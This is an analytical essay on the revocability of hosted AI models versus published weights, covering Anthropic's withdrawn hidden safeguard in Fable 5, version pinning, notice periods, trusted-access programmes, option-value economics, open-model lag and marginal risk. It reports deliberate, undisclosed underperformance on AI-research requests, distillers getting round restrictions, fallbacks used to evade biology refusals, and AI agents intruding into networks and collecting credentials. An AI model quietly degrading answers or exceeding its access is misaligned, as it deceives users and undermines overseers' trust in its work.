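When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, its filters openly passed questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. The model's 319-page system card, which reports on its safety testing, also described a safeguard hidden from users. If someone asked for help developing leading language models, such as building the systems that train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. The methods for doing this included rewriting the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and adding a small set of extra weights. Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserves the original.

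Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and had recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, said that the best model in the world could no longer be trusted for work in Lambert's field. A researcher could lose weeks to a deliberately poor answer, compared with a few minutes lost to a refusal, because the researcher may blame the idea, the data or a bug. Deliberately poor answers could also spoil measurements of the model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports critics' fears that academics would be unable to benchmark Fable 5 properly.

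Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Those requests would have come mostly from the small group of people who train language models, so that figure is a poor measure of the effect on them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the aim was to avoid speeding up AI development as a whole, and in particular to avoid helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most likely to ignore them. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how severe the risk was.

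This is a coherent reason for a restriction, but it applies awkwardly to a company that uses the same model for its own research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that the frontier would keep advancing while Anthropic gained power over everyone else. Safety and commercial motives would have produced much the same rule, so the rule is poor evidence of Anthropic's motive. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepted that Anthropic might have had both motives and still considered the restriction legitimate, but called hiding it from users a serious mistake. Another, *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, pointed out that Anthropic's launch announcement had not mentioned the hidden safeguard.

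Anthropic apologised on June 10 and said it had made the wrong trade-off. Under the revised system card, dated June 11, such requests go to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Lambert made a similar complaint in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, but had expected Anthropic to limit AI research eventually and lost more trust over the secrecy than over the limit.

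The reversal ended the secrecy, but Anthropic could still bring it back. Three months later, US security agencies recommended a similar tactic against suspected distillers. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a poor answer is the model's best or has been deliberately weakened. People who run published weights on their own machines don't have this worry, because nobody else can change the prompt or the model.

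### Fixed versions

The usual remedy for surprise changes is a fixed version. A customer requests a model by its date, and the provider does not change the weights until it retires that version. Chen and colleagues could compare GPT-4's March and June versions because OpenAI offered both at the same time.

Customers who stay on one version of a model can still see the service change, because the provider can change the filters around it. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters for AI research in June, for hacking in July and for biology over the summer, all without renaming the model.

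Freezing the filters too would solve this for the customer, but it would also preserve every known jailbreak. Attackers would only have to find the oldest version on sale. In early December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 models it had not yet retired, though it restricted some to vetted users. It can protect many models at once by patching a shared classifier. If a fault is in the weights, it has to correct each model separately, which it cannot do while keeping a version fixed.

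Anthropic faced this choice when it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Distillers had been extracting Claude's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's thinking. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company blocked this for new API accounts but exempted existing ones until later models, to avoid breaking customers' software. The exemption spared those customers some work, but it also left the trick available to any distiller who already had an account and made older accounts more attractive to buy or steal.

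A reasonable compromise is for providers to leave a model's weights unchanged, change only its filters, and publish a dated record of each change. Customers would still suffer from a bad filter, but they would know where to look for the cause. Researchers could at least report which filters were active during their experiments.

### Notice periods

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but its six most recent notices, all since December 2025, gave 60 to 62 days. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises six months' notice for generally available models and three months' notice for specialised variants.

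Two months' notice may be enough for a firm that can test a new model in an afternoon, but far too little for one that has to repeat a clinical trial. It does little for a researcher whose paper comes out a year later, except warn them to finish their experiments.

The two notice periods protect customers least in an emergency. OpenAI's promise has an exception for cases where "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The exception means OpenAI doesn't have to run a dangerous model for another six months, but it also leaves customers with no protection from the most disruptive kind of withdrawal. Fable 5's shutdown came less than five hours after the government's written order, and Anthropic could not have given users 60 days' notice.

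Some customers can also get Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or the version that Google manages. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates, so a model may stay available there longer than on Anthropic's own platforms. That helps customers who need more time, but it also means Anthropic has another copy to get withdrawn if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Trusted access

Lambert proposed letting academics and non-profit researchers use the models without the safeguards. Trusted-access programmes give similar access to vetted people in particular fields. They are the most direct answer to the Hugging Face problem because the provider knows who is asking.

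These programmes have been slow to arrive. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic had no clear timeline for a wider programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By September it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme. Its cybersecurity programme covered only some Opus and Sonnet models, with the stronger Mythos models to follow, and only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. Neither programme was for AI research, so Lambert's request remained unmet. Meanwhile, Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

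OpenAI moved faster on incident response. On August 7, three weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, it offered approved defenders a tier called Daybreak Blue, which covers incident response and malware analysis, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. That was too late to help Hugging Face. Even if the tier had existed in July, Hugging Face would have needed approval beforehand, because applying after an intruder is inside the network is probably too late.

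OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* suggests a narrower exception. The non-profit, which develops tools for controlling how people use data and models, wants customers to attach proof of who they are, where their logs came from and why they need them analysed. A provider could then approve that one job without lifting its safeguards more widely. This is a good idea for ordinary security work, but the proof is hardest to trust during a break-in. The agent inside Hugging Face had collected credentials for several of the company's systems, and an intruder with the right ones could have posed as the security team.

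If a provider blocks a new jailbreak for the public but exempts a thousand vetted organisations, a single careless one could still let an attacker use it. Approving fewer organisations reduces this risk but excludes more of the people the programme is meant to help.

With better filters, fewer people need an exemption. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them, and Anthropic expected its hacking filters to interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often. Ng's team might have been able to finish its review with this version.

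### Fallbacks and appeals

Anthropic's apps automatically switch a blocked Fable 5 request to another model, but on its API the request fails by default and returns a reason. API customers have to decide in advance whether another model should handle blocked requests. A customer who hasn't done this may discover that there is no fallback when the product stops working.

A fallback from the same provider works only if the provider allows at least one of its models to do the task. Hugging Face tried Opus as well as Fable and found both unhelpful. It now advises defenders to choose and test in advance a capable model they can run on their own infrastructure. This is a sensible precaution for a large company, but a small one may be unable to justify the servers or the staff time needed to test every important task on a second model.

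A fallback also lets customers get around justified corrections. The developers of the chikungunya platform had one and used it for the biology questions that Claude would refuse. If a provider makes its customers less dependent on its decisions, it also makes those decisions easier for abusers to ignore.

Users can appeal a decision without leaving the service, and some appeals against Anthropic's account bans succeed. But appeals take time, and an incident responder with a blocked request may need an answer within minutes. The quickest reversals have followed public protest, so a toxicologist with a wrongly blocked question and no audience can't expect one as fast. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within 24 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic dropped its hidden safeguard about a day after releasing it.

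To appeal effectively, people need to know why the system blocked them, but an attacker could use a detailed explanation to work out what to rewrite. Anthropic's API gives a category for each refusal, which is a fair compromise. The toxicologist can see from the category which access programme to apply to, while an attacker learns little about which words to change.

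## How much the ability to correct is worth

Being able to correct a model has drawbacks, including sudden changes and wrongly blocked requests. Whether the ability is worth these drawbacks depends on how much harm the corrections prevent, and on how much of that harm hosting would have prevented anyway by other means. Nobody has measured either amount, but economists have a theory of irreversible decisions that shows which facts matter most.

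### Hosting's other benefits

Developers who publish a model's weights give up more than the ability to correct it. A company that hosts the model can also monitor it for misuse and filter requests, and keeping the weights private delays the spread of the model's abilities.

Monitoring and correction depend heavily on each other. A developer needs its logs to decide whom to ban, but if it couldn't ban anyone or repair a filter, the logs would mostly just record harm. Monitoring would still have some value on its own, because the developer could warn people, as OpenAI eventually did after its agent broke into the Australian Medicare site.

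A filter can prevent a lot of harm even if nobody ever corrects it, but it weakens as people find jailbreaks, so comparing filtering with correction on launch day underrates correction. Suppose a new filter blocks 90 of every 100 harmful requests, and later bans stop half of the other ten. Correction then prevents five harmful answers, compared with the filter's 90. Now suppose a published jailbreak reduces the number the unpatched filter blocks to 30. Without correction, 70 requests get through. With the same bans and a patch that restores the original block rate, five do, so correction now prevents 65 harmful answers.

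Of the benefits of hosted access, delaying attackers depends least on the ability to correct a model. If a developer keeps its weights secure, attackers have to wait for a comparable model or obtain the ability some other way, even if the developer never bans a user. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this wait as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best hosted models can repair their systems. Correction is also worth more during this wait, because a ban is less effective against someone who can download an equally good model.

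### Option value

The economic argument for keeping a decision reversible comes from work on conservation. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a society deciding whether to develop or preserve a piece of wild land. The society can develop preserved land later, but it cannot restore a wilderness after building on it. Preserving the land therefore has extra value if people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, because they can still act on what they learn.

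Henry published the same idea in 1974, and economists call this extra value quasi-option value, or often just option value. The OECD explains that it exists only when a decision combines uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more. A developer deciding whether to publish weights faces all three. It does not know everything the model can do, it cannot take the weights back once they are published, and it will learn more as people use the model.

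Arrow and Fisher derived the argument for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result, so it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. It does depend on how people learn. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's case the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. With AI, the choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights affects what people find out. A hosting company can study its logs, while outside researchers can retrain published weights and may discover dangers that the company missed. If people learn much more from publishing than from hosting, the case for waiting is weaker, although the developer can't withdraw the published model in response to what it learns.

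Companies face similar choices when they invest in equipment they cannot resell. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how the theory of such investments relates to the theory of option value in environmental economics. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, applied the investment theory to the timing of AI releases. The paper distinguished cheap, reversible patches from costlier, less reversible changes, but did not compare hosting with open weights.

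### A two-period example

In a simple example of option value, a developer releases an AI model at the start of the first period, either as a hosted service or as open weights. At the end of that period, everyone learns whether the model is dangerous.

- *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous.
- *L* is the loss a dangerous model does in each period.
- *b* is the benefit the model yields in each period, whether or not it is dangerous.
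- *e* is the extra benefit of open weights in each period, such as private use and repeatable research.
- *r* is the probability that the developer of a hosted model manages to withdraw it after the first period if it is dangerous.
- *s* is the share of use that then moves to a substitute with the same benefits and dangers.

Published weights yield *b* + *e* − *pL* on average in each period. A hosted model yields *b* − *pL* in the first period, because the developer does not yet know about the danger. In the second period it yields the same amount plus whatever the withdrawal saves. With probability *pr* the model is dangerous and the withdrawal works. Society then avoids the loss *L* and gives up the benefit *b*, but only on the share of use, 1 − *s*, that does not move elsewhere. Over the two periods, hosting's advantage is therefore

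*pr*(1 − *s*)(*L* − *b*) − 2*e*.

The first term is the option value, and the second is what users give up by not having the weights. Let *p* = 0.05, *r* = 0.8, *L* = 100, *b* = 10 and *e* = 1. If nobody has a substitute, the option is worth 3.6 and hosting is better by 1.6. If three quarters of use moves to a substitute (*s* = 75%), the option is worth 0.9 and publishing is better by 1.1. Publishing becomes the better choice once *s* passes 44%.

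A developer can also host a model first and publish the weights only if it turns out to be safe, much as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3.

| Policy | Total value if nobody has a substitute | Total value if three quarters of use moves |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights at once | 12 | 12 |
| Host for both periods | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Host first, then publish if safe | 14.55 | 11.85 |

Hosting a model first and publishing its weights later does better than permanent hosting in both columns, because it keeps the ability to correct the model during the risky period and then gets most of the benefit of openness. When most users have a substitute, publishing immediately is still the best policy, but only very slightly. The example overstates the value of hosting first, because it assumes that a period of hosting reveals every danger.

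The option to withdraw a model can't prevent losses in the first period, when a dangerous model causes an average loss of 5 under any policy. This loss is larger than the value of the option, even when nobody has a substitute. If better testing before release halved the probability of danger, the value of permanent hosting in the first column would rise by 3.2, almost as much as the ability to withdraw the model adds. Publishing would then be slightly better than permanent hosting, because the developer would have less to correct in a safer model.

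### How far open models lag behind

When a company releases the world's best model, no substitute is quite as good, so *s* is low. It rises as other developers catch up. The most important substitutes are open-weight models, because people can run them without any provider's filters or bans. The lag between the best hosted and best open models is therefore a rough guide to how long a correction keeps its full value.

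The latest estimate puts open models about three months behind hosted ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from the release of the first hosted model with an equal or better score on a common index to the release of each open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It was still the best open model on December 3, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

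The lag grows until somebody publishes a better open model, then drops suddenly, so a measurement from a single date can mislead. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, with no steady trend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag in early 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

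Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly. In July 2026 AISI reported that the open model GLM-5.2 matched hosted models released four months earlier on 70 narrow hacking tasks. It matched a model released almost seven months earlier on simulated attacks against a whole company network. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. By October the best open model was GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

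*How far behind are open models?* combined 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may have trained their models, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. If so, some of the shorter estimates make open models look better than they are.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
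|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests and private tests | 4–6 months and 8–10 months |

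These differences are large enough to change the answer in the two-period example. Suppose the developer is equally likely to discover the danger in any month of the first year, and that no use moves elsewhere before an open model catches up, but three quarters does afterwards. With a lag of four months, *s* averages 0.5 and publishing is better by 0.2. With a lag of seven months, *s* averages about 0.31 and hosting is better by about 0.5. The break-even lag is just under five months. Other invented numbers would give a different break-even point, but the example shows how a few months of lag can decide whether the ability to revoke a model makes hosting better than publishing.

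Not everyone who can download an open model can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip take up to a year to match the frontier. A correction may therefore restrain an amateur for much longer than a well-funded group.

However, attacks with open models can cost less. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

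### Commey's model of who gets delayed

The two-period example uses a single figure for the share of users who move to substitutes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, argues that it matters who those users are. A state hacking agency can steal weights, buy access through a reseller or distil a hosted model, while a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may be unable to do any of these. Withholding a model could therefore delay defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to delay.

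Commey compares four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer hosts the model or limits access to approved users.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes them at once with few safeguards.

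Each group of users has a substitution rate, written λ, and waits an average of 1/λ years for an adequate substitute if the developer withholds the weights. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The model discounts later years at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so early access counts for more. A group's discounted time with the capability is then

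λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)],

which comes to 2.09 years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders. Adversaries have the advantage under restriction whenever their substitution rate is the higher of the two.

After a year of restriction, there is a 39% chance that a sophisticated adversary still has no substitute, and a 50% chance that a defender has none. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. But it helps opportunistic attackers most, because they have few alternatives and would not have looked for one. Commey therefore doesn't conclude that release is justified just because adversaries find substitutes faster.

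In a simplified version of the model, there can be a threshold above which release becomes the better policy. Let θ be the net loss from publishing if sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by all the discounted harm they could do with the capability. If θ is between 0 and 1, the threshold rate is

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

With θ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so publishing is better if adversaries would find a substitute within an average of 2.9 years. With θ = 0.8, they would have to find one within an average of about 8½ months. If θ is above 1, controlled access is better however quickly they find substitutes. This could happen, for instance, because open weights would attract too many opportunistic criminals. If θ is below 0, the other benefits of openness justify release on their own.

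A defender-first window succeeds in giving defenders a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. At Commey's starting values, defenders need about five months on average, and a 1.72-year window has about a 72% chance of success. If defenders needed two years on average and adversaries needed three months, a one-year window would succeed 11% of the time.

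Commey accounts for the value of being able to withdraw a model by subtracting a one-off irreversibility penalty from the value of each policy. The penalty starts at 0 for controlled access, 0.38 for safeguarded open weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones. Commey does not derive these penalties from a probability of discovering a danger and withdrawing the model, which is how the two-period example values revocability. Commey's calculation therefore cannot show what revocability is worth, but it can show how large the penalty for losing it would have to be to change the ranking of the policies.

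The table shows each policy's result at the starting values (higher is better) and how often each policy came first when Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs.

| Policy | Value at the starting point | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
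| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At the starting point, the irreversibility cost of safeguarded open weights would have to rise from 0.38 to about 0.73 before controlled access overtook them, and to about 1.1 before it also beat the defender-first window.

Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges chosen for illustration, with no evidence that each combination is equally likely, so the shares in the last column are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when Commey widened them. With the wider ranges, safeguarded open weights were best in 33.4%. The defender-first window was best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of those its lead was less than 0.01.

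The ranges also leave out the strongest case for revocability, which is the risk of a rare catastrophe. The irreversibility cost of safeguarded open weights never exceeds 0.65 in the main set of combinations or 0.90 in the wide set, but someone who fears such a catastrophe might set it at 5 or 50. None of the 2,048 combinations represents that view, so the low share for controlled access is not evidence against it.

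The results are more useful for showing which factors matter most. The share for controlled access rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. It fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness grew across their range. The speed of adversaries' substitution had a smaller effect, with the share falling from 25.3% to 12.9%. An argument that covers only how soon China or a criminal gang will have a similar model therefore leaves out some of the biggest influences.

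Commey warns against converting the four-month lag of open models into a substitution rate of three a year, because the gap between release dates is not the time a particular group needs to put a substitute to use. Defenders can use a new open model too, so a short lag raises the substitution rate for both groups. If the rates rose to 3.25 for adversaries and 3 for defenders, the adversaries' lead in discounted access would shrink from 0.18 years to 0.02, and withholding a model would do little to delay either group.

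### Marginal risk

Much of the case for open weights relies on marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a published model can provide only information that is already in library books, being unable to recall it matters very little.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the added risk from open models. An analyst describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences that exist without them. The analyst then sets out the evidence of added risk, how easily people could defend against it, and the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six did not show an added risk, though there could still be one.

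"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a paper from early 2024, assessed the marginal risk of open models in two examples. It found the risk low for finding software flaws, partly because attackers and defenders already had automated tools. It found a considerable added risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, since an image model adapted to a particular person made the abuse much easier. Being unable to recall a model is therefore harmful when it can make such images, but did little harm at the time when it could find software flaws.

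The judgement about hacking shows how quickly such an assessment can become outdated. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. A developer that published a model in 2024 because its marginal risk was low could not withdraw it when its users gained better tools for it.

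If each developer uses the latest open model as the baseline for judging a new one, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to the frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using a developer's previous open-weight release as the baseline for its next one.

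Competitors' future models raise a similar problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. The paper also recommends measuring the added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Marginal risk is still a sound idea. The share *s* in the two-period example measures what people could do without the model, and leaving it out would exaggerate the value of hosting. But a developer should use a baseline that its own releases cannot change, and track total risk separately. OpenAI made a related adjustment when it tested gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, it gave added harm more weight than in its earlier releases because it could do so little about the model after publication.

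Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The second gap matters more for revocability, because the option to withdraw a model is most useful against dangers its developer did not foresee and so could not plan for.

### How much evidence a government should need

In the summer of 2026, American officials considered restricting companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter in defence of open weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban and declined it. The founder of the Drupal web software project, Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, set out a test for such decisions. Before a government blocks a release, it should have clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

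1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools?
2. Would blocking the release substantially reduce that danger, without just moving access to another country or website?

Buytaert defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, and by July 2026 had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had crossed that threshold. But Buytaert expects one to do so eventually and accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release.

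The second question is close to the question of how large *s* is, and it is a good test of whether a restriction would achieve anything. The demand for clear evidence on the first question is harder to accept when the possible loss is very large, because hosting can then be better than publishing even when the probability of danger is too low to count as clear evidence. In the two-period example, hosting is better whenever that probability exceeds 2.8% if nobody has a substitute, or 5.6% if half of use would move to one.

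When losses are rarer and larger, the required probability is even smaller. If *p* is one in a thousand, *L* is 100,000, and three quarters of use moves to substitutes, hosting is still better by 18. The option is worth about 20, even though the model is almost certainly safe.

Past experience can't settle whether a probability that small is realistic. Özcan and colleagues caution against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. That absence is some evidence, but only weak evidence if catastrophes are rare. If fifty open models each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 61% chance that none of them caused one. The earlier models were also less capable, so their record may not apply to the next one.

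An analyst can use rare catastrophes to justify almost anything by making *L* large enough. The argument also applies to hosting, so anyone who counts improbable disasters from published weights has to count those from hosting too. Commey allows for severe one-off losses under controlled access, such as a break-in at the provider, political capture, or the simultaneous failure of services that depend on one company. In the first version of the two-period example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hosting disaster with a loss of 2,000 would add an expected loss of 2, more than cancelling hosting's lead of 1.6.

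The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may impose a useless rule, while waiting for strong evidence may allow serious harm. Waiting is often reasonable when the harm is reversible. But publishing a model's weights removes the chance to act on later evidence, so the usual advice to wait and see supports delaying publication at least as much as it supports delaying regulation.

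The amount of evidence needed should also depend on who is deciding. A developer that hosts its own model for six months before publishing the weights gives up a little openness and can change its mind. It can reasonably do this on a suspicion alone, although outsiders have reason to doubt its motives because it profits from hosting. A government that forbids publication overrides the developer and may protect the largest companies from competition, so it should need more evidence. It could reduce the harm from a mistaken ban by making the ban temporary and requiring officials to justify each extension.

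Even a well-founded ban may achieve little. If the US government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo on December 1, 2026, people could still have downloaded the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been available for almost four weeks. Unless Ergo had some dangerous skill that Kimi lacked, blocking it would have failed Buytaert's second question. Blocking Kimi's release would have made a bigger difference, but the US government had no power to stop Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing it.
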